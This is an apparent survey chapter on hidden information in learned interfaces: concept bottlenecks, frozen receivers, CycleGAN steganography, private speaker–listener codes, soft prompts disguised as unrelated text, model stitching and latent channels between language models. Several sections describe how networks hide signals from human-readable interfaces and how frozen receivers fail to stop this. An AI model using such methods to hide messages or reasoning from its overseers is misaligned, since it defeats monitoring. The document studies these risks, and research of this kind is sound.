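When a sender and receiver are trained together, they can develop a private code, in which the sender shifts a concept value slightly and the receiver learns what the shift means. One proposed safeguard is to train the receiver on true concept labels, freeze its weights, and then train only the sender. The receiver could never learn that 0.83 for spotted wings means something different from 0.86, so there would seem to be no benefit in the sender adding extra information.

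A frozen receiver already responds in some way to every possible combination of interface values, including combinations that never occurred in its training. A sender can learn which combinations produce the output that the sender's training rewards, even though the receiver can't learn a code.

### How a sender learns through fixed weights

If E is the final error, z the interface values and θ the sender's weights, the gradient for the sender is

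∂E/∂θ = (∂E/∂z)(∂z/∂θ).

The first factor is how much the error changes as each interface value changes. It depends on the receiver's weights, but the software can compute it even when those weights are frozen. This is why the sender's weight in the one-weight example could move from 0.5 to 0.74 while the receiver's weight stayed at 3.

Suppose a frozen receiver scores a certain species of thrush at four times the value for spotted wings, and the correct score for one photograph is 3. The bird's wings are out of view, so the concept label is 0, but the sender can recognise the species by its beak. If a is the value it reports for spotted wings, the final error is (3 − 4a)², which is zero at a = 0.75. Adding a penalty for misreporting the concept gives

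(3 − 4a)² + λa²,

which is lowest at a = 12/(16 + λ). The best value is 0.71 when λ is 1 and 0.10 when λ is 100. A heavier penalty shrinks the false report, but no finite penalty removes it.

Engineers use the same mechanism for harmless purposes. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) describes an image encoder trained with gradients passed back through a frozen language model. The language model had been trained only on text, but the encoder learned to produce vectors that caused the language model to write captions for pictures.

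### Bird experiments with unaveraged labels

In exploratory experiments published as an online forum post, a researcher tested how receivers respond to senders they did not train with. The experiments used concept bottleneck models for the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, with 109 attributes and 200 species. Each sender was Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, followed by a small new network for each concept. The receiver was another small network.

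Koh and colleagues averaged the attribute labels within each species. The forum researcher trained on each photograph's own labels instead, which made the task much harder and widened the differences between training methods.

The researcher also replaced all the interface values with true concept values and measured accuracy, as a rough test of whether the receiver used the concepts as humans understand them. The true values came from averaged labels, which are less noisy.

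| Training | Accuracy with the sender's values | Accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | about 50% or 40% |

The post gives 50% for independent training in one place and 40% in another, and does not explain the difference. The ranking is the same with either figure. The sequential figures may be somewhat low, because models that put more weight on concepts took longer to train and every run stopped after 150 passes through the data.

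Joint training added about 30 percentage points of accuracy, but its receiver depended so heavily on something other than the concepts that it nearly failed when given their true values. The independent receiver is the natural one to freeze, since it learned from true labels and did best with true concepts. But it was almost useless with its actual sender, so retraining the sender against it could raise accuracy considerably by changing the sender's values to suit the receiver.

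### A receiver that did better with unfamiliar senders

The researcher then trained joint models with different values of λ, the weight on the concept error, and passed each sender's outputs to every model's receiver. For each sender, the receiver trained with it was the most accurate. Accuracy fell smoothly as the difference between the sender's λ and the receiver's λ grew.

The most important result for the frozen-receiver proposal is that the sequential receiver, trained only on the outputs of one finished sender, was more accurate on values from the jointly trained senders. This was true even of senders trained with a low λ, whose concept values one would expect to be the most distorted.

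Much of the extra information about species was therefore already in a form that this receiver could use. The researcher's explanation is that the joint senders had changed when they switched a concept on, without requiring the receiver to treat that concept differently. For example, a sender that recognised a thrush by its beak could report spotted wings whether or not the photograph showed them. The receiver would respond to "spotted wings" as it always had, and the final answer would improve. This would be hard to notice because the values would look like an ordinary description of a thrush.

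The experiment did not test the safeguard, because no sender trained against the frozen receiver. The joint senders had trained with their own receivers but also worked with the sequential one, which shows that some senders can pass more information through it. The experiment does not show whether gradient descent would find such senders from a sequential starting point, how much accuracy would improve, or how far the concept values would drift. The researcher expected that retraining the sender alone would raise accuracy, which seems likely because the training would optimize for accuracy directly.

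The comparison also used training photographs. The joint senders had learned to help identify the species in those images, so their advantage could be smaller on new ones.

### Similar hiding places in separately trained models

When two joint models differed only in the random starting weights of their new layers, each receiver worked well with the other's sender throughout training. The models were therefore learning similar encodings at a similar pace. The researcher had planned to suppress hidden information by mixing senders during training, but this plan relied on separate models hiding information in unrelated ways, which these models did not do.

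Some changes to training made the encodings less alike. When one model used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, accuracy across the pair fell but remained far above that of the sequential model. A large difference in λ lowered accuracy much more.

The similarity depended on the shared pretrained network, since models trained entirely from random weights did not exchange information in this way. Those models were also far less accurate than the pretrained ones, so they may have failed because they learned less reliable features, and the researcher treated the comparison as preliminary. If shared pretraining is the cause, freezing a receiver offers less protection when the new sender comes from the same pretrained network as the old one.

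The researcher also looked for where the extra information went by comparing the entropy of each concept's labels with the average difference between the sequential and joint senders' values for that concept. A concept that is true of half the photographs has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is true of 2% has 0.14 bits. The differences were consistently larger for low-entropy concepts. The strength of this correlation varied a good deal between models and was greater when λ was higher.

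This is surprising at first, because a concept that hardly varies should be easy to predict correctly. The researcher concluded that joint training puts extra information into units that would otherwise carry little. That is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the values moved, not how much each movement reveals about the species.

If a unit encodes only the label of a concept that rarely varies, it can't carry much information about the species, since a label with 0.14 bits of entropy can convey at most 0.14 bits. These units are therefore a good place to look for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test based on a similar idea. The test ranks concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the final answer, starting with the weakest. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the first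 few concepts and another on the model's values for them. If the classifier trained on the model's values predicts the answer better, the units carry information beyond the true labels.

All the bird results come from one dataset, and the researcher described the work as unfinished. Experiments in other fields come closer to testing a frozen receiver directly.

### Hidden signals in translated maps

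CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, trains two networks together. In one application, the first network turns aerial photographs into street maps, and the second turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards maps that look real and reconstructions that match the original photograph. The map is therefore an interface that should make sense to people, much like a layer of concepts.

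Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructions contained details that were not visible in the map. In one example, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed solid grey there, but the second network restored the dots exactly. Increasing the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern across areas that had looked blank. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

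They then held the second network, the receiver, fixed and changed only its input. Starting from an arbitrary map, they used gradients to adjust the pixels until the network produced a photograph of their choice. This worked for almost any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The receiver didn't have to learn a new code, because its existing responses were enough.

The receiver's earlier training still mattered. As the two networks trained together, the change needed to produce a chosen photograph became smaller. Chu and colleagues interpret this as the receiver cooperating by becoming easier to steer. They also cite work in which the same kind of attack on a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator, required visible changes. Freezing a receiver before it trains with a sender would prevent this cooperation and might force a hidden signal to be stronger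 and easier to detect, but it would not block the signal altogether.

Later researchers treated the hidden signals as a known behaviour of CycleGAN. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses them to stop an image translator from adding objects that have no counterpart in the source image.

### Speakers trained against a fixed listener

These map experiments used gradients to adjust individual inputs. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained an entire sender against a frozen receiver. The sender, a speaker network, saw three pictures of coloured shapes and wrote a message of up to ten tokens. The receiver, a listener network, had to pick the target picture from the message. The listener was trained on correct descriptions such as "blue circle" before its weights were frozen.

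The team passed gradients through the listener to the speaker, using an approximation that makes this possible for discrete words. They compared a vocabulary of 15 tokens, all from the descriptions, with one of about 51,000. To see whether the messages had shared meaning, they tested each speaker with a listener that had learned from other descriptions of the same kind. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

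| Vocabulary | Accuracy with the training listener | Accuracy with another listener | Tokens that belong to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

These figures are for new sets of pictures, so the large-vocabulary speaker had learned a code that worked reliably on unfamiliar examples. But the code worked with only one listener, and almost none of its tokens related to shapes or colours. The speaker established this private code even though the listener had been trained only on honest messages and its weights did not change.

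Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. For messages unlike any in its training, the listener should have spread its probability across the pictures, but it still strongly favoured one, and the speaker learned which nonsense messages led to which choice. Training the speaker against the average of up to 30 separately trained listeners helped, because they tended to choose different pictures for the same nonsense message. Accuracy with new listeners rose, and 48% of tokens came from the descriptions.

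This was a harsh test because the speaker was trained only to make the listener choose correctly. In a concept bottleneck model, training would normally also penalize the sender for wrong concept values. The results with 15 tokens suggest that a restricted interface can keep messages fairly meaningful, although accuracy still fell by 10 percentage points with a different listener.

Freezing does have some benefit over joint training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained speakers to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes. Some trained together with a listener, and others with a fixed listener that had learned from human-written captions. The listener supplied only a reward for each message, with no gradient passing through it. People then tried to pick the right scene from the speakers' messages:

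| Speaker | Joint listener | People, after joint training | Fixed listener | People, after fixed-listener training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning network, fine-tuned on rewards | 79% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Captioning and rewards trained together | 94% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Frozen captioning network, first method of choosing a caption | 92% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Frozen captioning network, second method | 83% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

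A listener that does much better than people is a sign that the messages carry something people can't read. Training with a fixed listener instead of jointly reduced this gap from 10 percentage points to 6 for the first speaker, from 23 to 12 for the second and from 11 to 7 for the third. The fourth speaker had no such gap under joint training and a 1-point gap with the fixed listener. People did better with three of the four speakers when the listener was fixed, but only by 1 to 6 points, some of which could be chance.

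A coded message can look like an ordinary caption. In one example from joint training, the speaker could use only captions that people had written, and it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the caption had come to mean something more specific to both networks than its words did, such as a hat of a particular colour. A frozen listener can't adapt to the speaker in this way, but it may already respond to some captions in idiosyncratic ways that a speaker can learn to use.

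### Vectors that do one task and read as another

Frozen language models offer another way to test whether a person could notice what a sender has learned. Engineers can adapt such a model to a task by placing a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt or continuous prompt, before its input. These vectors are trained in the same way as those that encode whole passages of text, but a single prompt has to work for every example of a task.

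The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose own input vector is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights. The training objective was

task error + γ × distance from a chosen text,

where γ sets the strength of the pull towards the text. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 of them random sentences.

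With γ at 0.01, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% on average, and accuracy was less than 2% lower than with an unconstrained prompt of the same length. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts pulled towards a correct description of their task did no better than those pulled towards irrelevant text.

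This is possible because each word is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors. Small movements within the region don't change which word is nearest, but the layers above can turn them into large differences in output. The effect was weaker for four-token prompts and stronger in larger models, with the loss of accuracy falling from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues describe how a company might exploit this by selling a prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority, then reassuring customers with the prompt's harmless nearest-word translation. The researchers deliberately trained the prompts to stay close to misleading text, so their experiments show that such prompts are easy to make, but not that ordinary training produces them.

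Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) later found, in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, that soft prompts are more readable than their nearest words suggest. Their method, InSPEcT, copies the values that a soft prompt produces inside the frozen model into a second run, in which the same model completes a list of task descriptions. The model often described the task correctly, and its descriptions improved as the prompts became more accurate.

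Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate copy of the language model to translate soft prompts into words. The translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance when used as ordinary prompts, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. The translator learned from descriptions of what each task was, so it can't explain how a prompt solves the task. Both teams tested their methods on ordinary soft prompts, so a prompt optimised to resemble a misleading text might still escape these methods.

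The choice of reading method also matters for vectors that come from images. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 vision-language models, most of them built by training an adapter between a frozen image network and a frozen language model. It found interpretable matches for 68% of the image vectors by comparing them with the language model's internal values for words in full sentences, and for 32% by using the nearest-word method.

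Even a readable vector can have effects that aren't apparent from its content. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of about 50 million weights to pass images to several frozen language models. The training answers contained no written reasoning, and the adapters learned to make the models answer immediately. With reasoning mode switched on, the smallest model (4 billion weights) reasoned in only 19% of its responses on a difficult exam with pictures. The models' weights had not changed, so the image vectors were acting partly as an instruction to skip the reasoning.

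Training the adapters further, with rewards for reasoning and correct answers, restored the behaviour. Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of control is weak in both directions. What an adapter conveys works like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger instruction can override it, including one that the designers added for safety.

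## Joining networks that were trained apart

Retraining a sender to suit a frozen receiver changes what crosses the interface. Engineers can instead keep both modules frozen and train only a small adapter between them. They usually need an adapter because networks trained apart arrange their interface values differently. Two copies of the bird network trained from different random weights might work equally well, but the first interface unit in one might correspond to the second in the other, with a different scale and the opposite sign. A layer of eight units has 40,320 possible orders, and ordinary training doesn't favour any of them.

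### How stitching works

Model stitching uses such an adapter to measure how well one network can work with another's interface values. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the technique in 2015. It has four steps:

1. Train networks A and B separately and freeze both.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the lower half of A, g_A, as the sender and the upper half of B, f_B, as the receiver.
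3. Put a simple layer s between the halves and train only s.
4. Measure the error of the stitched network, f_B(s(g_A(x))), on new examples and compare it with the error of the original network B.

If E is the error and g_B is the lower half that B had before the cut, the result is

stitching penalty = min over s of E(f_B ∘ s ∘ g_A) − E(f_B ∘ g_B).

If B gets 6% of images wrong and the stitched network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means B's upper half does better with A's values than with B's own.

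The stitching layer is usually a single linear map plus constants. For the two-unit interface of the bird network, it would have only six adjustable numbers. Researchers keep it small for the same reason they keep probes simple.

There are two common ways to fit the layer. Task-error fitting minimises the average error between f_B(s(g_A(x))) and the correct answer y, with the gradient passing back through the frozen receiver. Direct matching minimises the average distance between s(g_A(x)) and g_B(x), the values the receiver normally gets for the same input. It uses neither the labels nor the receiver's layers, and a standard least-squares formula gives the best linear solution.

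### How much accuracy survives

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) used task-error fitting on image networks. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most 3% at any layer. It was at most 5% when the sender had learned its features from unlabelled images and the receiver came from a network trained on labels. The penalty was high when the sender was untrained, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer was not doing the recognition by itself.

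Some senders improved the receiver. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network whose own layers had trained on 10,000. Lower layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. These gains were not guaranteed, because a better sender could have learned features that the weaker receiver could not use.

The early layers of a sender trained for a coarser task can also work for a receiver with a finer one. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked as well for a ten-class receiver as the receiver's own lower layers did. In the duck example, this suggests that the early layers of a sender trained to separate water birds from land birds would still distinguish a mallard from a teal.

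Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared the two ways of fitting the layer on three kinds of image network. On ResNet-20, task-error fitting kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it in the worst case, after the first layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed almost completely at several others. It counts all differences between values equally, so it can leave a small error in the direction to which the receiver is most sensitive. Task-error fitting was most reliable when it started from the direct-matching solution.

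Geometric measures of similarity often don't match these results. In one comparison by Bansal and colleagues, a standard measure called CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses a related measure to derive an upper limit on the error after stitching. Such a limit could explain why similar layers stitch well, but it would not rule out dissimilar layers stitching well too.

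### Stitches between layers with different jobs

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image networks with 10 to 18 layers, trying every combination of layers instead of only corresponding ones. Each sender layer worked well with almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to work well with only one or two at a similar depth. Even the last block of one network could feed the first block of another, although the receiver's early layers normally process edges and textures.

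One fairly innocent explanation is that the stitching layer simply passes on the class information. A late layer already encodes most of the information that matters for the class, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. But the stitching layer still has to express those bits in values that the receiver classifies correctly, and those values may not resemble the receiver's usual inputs. Hernandez and colleagues called the possibility that they don't the hacking hypothesis, and tested it by measuring how far the stitched values were from the usual ones. Fitting the stitching layer to task error usually left the values farther away than direct matching did, but the difference was smaller than predicted, and the team drew no firm conclusion.

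Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence. They stitched layers within the same network as well as between networks, then checked which sender layer gave the best accuracy for each receiver. Within one network, a layer should match itself best. Between two networks of the same design, the best match should be the corresponding layer. The table shows how often each fitting method identified the right layer:

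| Fitting method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task error | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the eight-block ResNets and 8.3% of the time for the twelve-block transformers. Direct matching therefore solves the first test but is hardly better than guessing when the layers come from different transformers.

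Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal values from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detector completely separated the values produced by task-error fitting from the normal ones, even though the stitched network was very accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, where the stitching layer initially passed the values through unchanged and training then moved them away from normal. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classified the values as normal.

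This is the same weakness that let a speaker learn a private code for a frozen listener, but here only a single linear layer is trained. If a stitch fitted to task error succeeds, the sender's values contain enough information for the task, and a simple map can make the receiver use it. Success doesn't show that the two networks represent the input similarly, or that a reading method developed for the receiver's normal values will work on the stitched ones. Failure is more informative, because if even this kind of fitting can't join two layers, they are probably incompatible.

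### A repair based on what the sender ignores

Two networks can also reach the same answer from different evidence. Smith, Mannering and Marcu found in 2025 that stitching can make such networks look alike, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) builds on that finding. Suppose one network recognises cats by their shape and the other by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture. Both interfaces signal "cat", so a stitching layer can translate one signal into the other.

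The repair changes the images used to train the stitching layer. For each training image, the researchers start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender produces almost the same interface values as it does for the original. The new image may look nothing like the original to a person. The researchers then run the new image through the complete network from which the receiver came, and train the stitching layer to reproduce that network's response.

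If both networks rely on the same evidence, the receiver's network also classifies the new image as a cat, and the stitching layer learns a useful translation. If they rely on different evidence, the receiver's network gives an unrelated answer, so the stitching layer learns the wrong translation and does badly on ordinary test images. The method depends on using the receiver's network as the teacher, because the new image would still have the original label "cat", and training on that label would hide the disagreement.

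In the main test, a sender that relied on added pixels scored high on ordinary stitching at deep layers. With the repair, its agreement with the receiver's original network fell to chance. In another test, neither network had been trained on the added pixels, but the pixels were present while the stitching layer trained. Ordinary stitching learned to use them, and the repair removed most of this effect.

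The repair answers the objection about different evidence fairly well, but much of the objection about different jobs remains. The main experiments join corresponding layers, so they don't show whether the method would reject the long-distance stitches that Hernandez and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the scores against. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, and the best version of the method varied with the type of network.

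### Training parts so that they can be swapped

Engineers who plan to exchange modules between networks can avoid stitching by training the networks to be compatible. Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, trained two image classifiers on different photo collections with nine classes in common. They cut both in the middle, joined each sender to the other's receiver with no adapter, and measured accuracy on the common classes.

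Three methods encouraged compatibility between the networks. The first started both networks from the same random weights. The other two had both senders feed a shared extra receiver, which learned either to tell how far an image had been rotated or to name the common classes. A shared receiver has only one set of weights, so both senders must produce values that work with it.

| Training | Accuracy after swapping |
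|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Same starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation task | 50.1% |
| Shared classification task | 65.8% |
| All three | 76.7% |
| No swap (upper limit) | 85.6% |

None of the three ways of training reduced the networks' accuracy on their original tasks. When both networks were trained on the same photo collection, some combinations of methods reached the upper limit, so the remaining gap in the table probably comes from differences between the collections.

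The networks don't have to train at the same time. Gygli and colleagues also trained the first network with the two extra receivers, froze those receivers, and used them to train the second network later. Accuracy after swapping was 72.7%, only 4 percentage points lower. The frozen receivers work as a standard that a new sender can meet without access to the old sender or its data.

Such a standard is harder to impose on networks that have already been trained. When the two networks started from different pretrained weights instead of different random ones, accuracy with the rotation task fell from 50.1% to 19.7%. The two senders didn't have to produce the same values to be compatible. Their values were more alike with the rotation task (average correlation 0.38) than with the classification task (0.19), but the classification task gave better results after swapping.

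The averages that the networks' normalisation layers stored during training were unreliable after a swap, so the team recalculated them from each batch of test images. This limits the claim that the parts fit together without adjustment.

### Translating between existing networks

Many useful existing networks were trained without a shared standard. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) translate between such networks using anchors, which are examples that both networks have encoded. Suppose one network represents two anchors, a mallard and a teal, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn counterclockwise maps both anchors correctly from the first network to the second. If the same rotation holds for other birds, one at (1, 1) in the first network should be at (−1, 1) in the second.

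Real interfaces have hundreds of dimensions, and the fit is only approximate. If the rows of X and Y hold the two networks' values for the same anchors, the best rotation or reflection from X to Y is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. This is a restricted form of direct matching. The calculation doesn't use the receiver, so it can't exploit how the receiver responds to unusual values.

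Maiorca and colleagues tested this with frozen image and text networks as senders and small linear classifiers as receivers. On CIFAR-10, a classifier was right 95% of the time with its own sender, 16% with another sender's untranslated values, and 93% after rotation. On a set of photos with 100 classes, the figures were 76%, 7% and 71%. Accuracy sometimes dropped more on text. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries by topic, it fell from 78% to 66%.

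An earlier method, relative representations, describes each example by its similarity to the anchors instead of by its original values. Any sender can then use the same format, but the receiver must train on it first. The method reached 80% in the same CIFAR-10 test.

A rotation can only turn or mirror the whole set of values, yet it recovers most of the accuracy, so these pretrained networks must arrange their final features in similar ways. But the receivers were simple classifiers attached to the senders' outputs, so the results are weaker evidence about interfaces in the middle of a deep network, where small errors pass through many more layers.

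### Replacing a sender with a newer version

Large search systems face this problem when they upgrade an encoder. A company encodes millions of pictures as vectors and stores them in a collection called a gallery. A second encoder turns each query into a vector, and the system finds the closest vectors in the gallery. Switching to a better query encoder normally makes the stored vectors useless, because the new query vectors have a different layout. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) describes the goal of compatible training as making new queries work at least as well as old ones on the existing gallery, so that the company can replace stored vectors gradually.

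Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, give the formal definition, which comes from 2020 work by Shen and colleagues. Let d be a distance and h_i the vector for example i. For every pair of examples i and j,

d(h_i^new, h_j^old) ≤ d(h_i^old, h_j^old) if they belong to the same class, and

d(h_i^new, h_j^old) ≥ d(h_i^old, h_j^old) if they don't.

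Checking every pair is impractical for a large gallery, so researchers usually test search accuracy instead.

Shen and colleagues met this goal by freezing the old classifier and training the new encoder to work with it. However, *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) notes that compatible encoders often perform worse than encoders trained without this constraint. A company can instead train the new encoder freely and add an adapter that maps its vectors into the old layout, as in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026). The simplest way to train the adapter is to minimise the squared distance between each adapted new vector and the corresponding old one. This keeps the stored gallery usable, but if the adapted vectors match the old ones exactly, the new queries are no better than the old ones.

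In *RELAY*, Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026) treat the upgrade as a series of frozen interfaces. They first train a new query encoder against the frozen old gallery, aiming for good search results rather than a copy of the old vectors. They then freeze the query encoder and train a new picture encoder to work with it. The same query vector can therefore search both old and new picture vectors while the company replaces the old ones. An optional final step adjusts the query encoder to the finished gallery.

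The researchers tested three upgrades and compared them with ordinary joint training of both new encoders. The score is the share of text queries for which the right picture came first:

| Upgrade | Old system | Old gallery, RELAY queries | Old gallery, joint queries | New gallery, RELAY | New gallery, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, retrained | 61.05% | 71.28% | 67.45% | 73.46% | 74.02% |
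| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.09% | 59.74% | 0.06% | 72.18% | 73.15% |
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.05% | 69.71% | 0.03% | 75.57% | 75.58% |

When the new encoder came from a different pretrained network than the old one, joint training produced queries that did no better on the old gallery than guessing, which would score 0.06% on average across test collections of 1,000 and 5,000 pictures. When both encoders started from the same pretrained network, the new one's queries beat the old system without any compatible training. In the bird experiments, receivers also worked with each other's senders only when the models shared pretraining.

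RELAY's final scores are within 1 percentage point of those from joint training, so compatibility did little to lower performance here. The figures come from one run per upgrade, and a rival method did slightly better than RELAY on the old gallery in the upgrade from CLIP.

Good results before and after an upgrade don't guarantee good results during it. The rival method BT² had an accuracy of 61.27% on the old gallery and 72.32% on the new one, but only 13.81% when a tenth of the pictures had new vectors. Each version ranked its own pictures well, but their scores were on different scales, so one version's pictures could rank above better matches from the other. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to convert each version's scores to a common scale, which raised the 13.81% to 61.42%. RELAY also needed this correction. In the upgrade from CLIP, its lowest accuracy during the replacement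 was 36.60% without the correction and 58.99% with it.

### Passing internal values between language models

Language models normally exchange text, which every model can read but takes time to produce and process. Several groups have tried to pass internal values directly. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to translate values from the middle of one frozen language model into those of another.

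The first test checked whether the translated values resembled the right ones. For each of 20 new questions, the researcher translated the sender's values and looked for the closest match among the receiver's own values for all 20. This match was correct 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, whose receiver had a different kind of architecture, it was correct 5% of the time.

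The second test checked whether the receiver used the information. The receiver got a prompt containing only "Answer:", and the software replaced the receiver's internal values at the last position with the translated ones. The receiver then wrote up to 25 tokens. The researcher encoded this text with the receiver and checked whether the closest of the 20 questions was the one given to the sender. As a control, the software inserted the values for a different question.

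| Sender and receiver | Right values inserted | Wrong values inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All three pairs had done about equally well on the first test, so a good match between values did not predict an effect on the output. The one positive result is also weak, since it rests on 7 successes in 30 runs covering only ten questions and barely reached statistical significance. Only the general subject seems to have got through. When the question was how many wheels a bicycle has, the receiver wrote about the number of legs on animals.

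A channel built for a particular task can carry much more precise information. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of a frozen diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several rounds. A trained encoder compresses the sender's internal values into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and a trained adapter feeds them to the receiver.

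An improvement in accuracy would not prove that the message's content mattered. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) explains that a message can change a receiver's behaviour without the receiver using the sender's specific information, and proposes changing the message while keeping everything else fixed. Gazzaev and colleagues did this by substituting a message from another example:

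| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of invented facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Looking up a code in the other copy's table | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions, with one key fact given to each copy | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

The receiver used the content of the messages, since a wrong message was worse than none on two of the tasks. Timing also mattered. On the science questions, a single message just before the answer gave 87.8%, better than the four rounds of messages in the table. On the lookup task, one late message gave only 10.8%, because the second copy could not reply until it had received the code to look up.

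### When an interface works beyond one pair

The most general interfaces in these experiments use a reference point that isn't specific to any one pair of modules. Ricci and colleagues use class labels as that reference point. Training a classifier on three species pushes its outputs towards (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), as it does for any other classifier trained on the same labels in the same order. After centring, these three corners lie 120° apart in every such network. A query encoded by a new network can therefore be compared with vectors stored from an old one, even if the two were trained independently. Adding a fourth species changes the angles to about 109°, but a fixed formula corrects for this. The team proves that the compatibility conditions then hold on average, under assumptions about how tightly each class clusters. The vectors need one number per class, and the networks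 must share an agreed set of labels.

A shared receiver can play the same role. Gygli and colleagues trained three senders of different designs with one receiver on five classes of photos, then froze the senders. They extended the receiver to ten classes using the values from only one sender. When they attached it to the other two, it classified 91.7% and 91.6% of photos correctly, compared with 94.6% and 93.3% for networks of those two designs trained on all ten classes. None of the senders had trained on the five new classes, so the interface worked across senders and, to some extent, across tasks. But all the photos came from the same collection, and a very different task might need details that the senders discard.

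An adapter fitted to the error of one receiver on one task has no such reference point. Many of the adapters that join image networks to language models are of this kind. Such an adapter may still transfer, but only a test with a new receiver or a new task can show that. Gazzaev and colleagues tested their channels on tasks not used in training and found no detectable benefit. This may be because training rewarded the encoder for preserving the letter of the correct answer on the science questions, and the requested position or the code on the lookup task. A message that mainly encodes "answer C" helps a receiver choose among eight options but does not help it find the right row of a table.

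## Ways to limit what an interface carries

Training an ordinary concept bottleneck model encourages each unit to carry all the information about its concept, but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information too. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) therefore argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that such a layer is not a true bottleneck. For example, suppose a unit for spotted wings outputs 0.83 for thrushes and 0.97 for other birds with spotted wings. Both values correctly indicate spotted wings, but the difference between them also reveals which birds are thrushes.

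Engineers have tried to limit what an interface carries by penalising the extra information, rounding it away, giving it a separate channel, or keeping only what several networks encode alike. Each method has a drawback, and one researcher argues that the extra information is often worth keeping.

### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues state the missing requirement as

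I(z_i; x | c_i) = 0,

where z_i is the value of unit i, c_i is the true value of its concept and x is the image. For someone who already knows whether the wings are spotted, the unit's value should reveal nothing more about the photograph. They call a model trained towards this condition a minimal concept bottleneck model.

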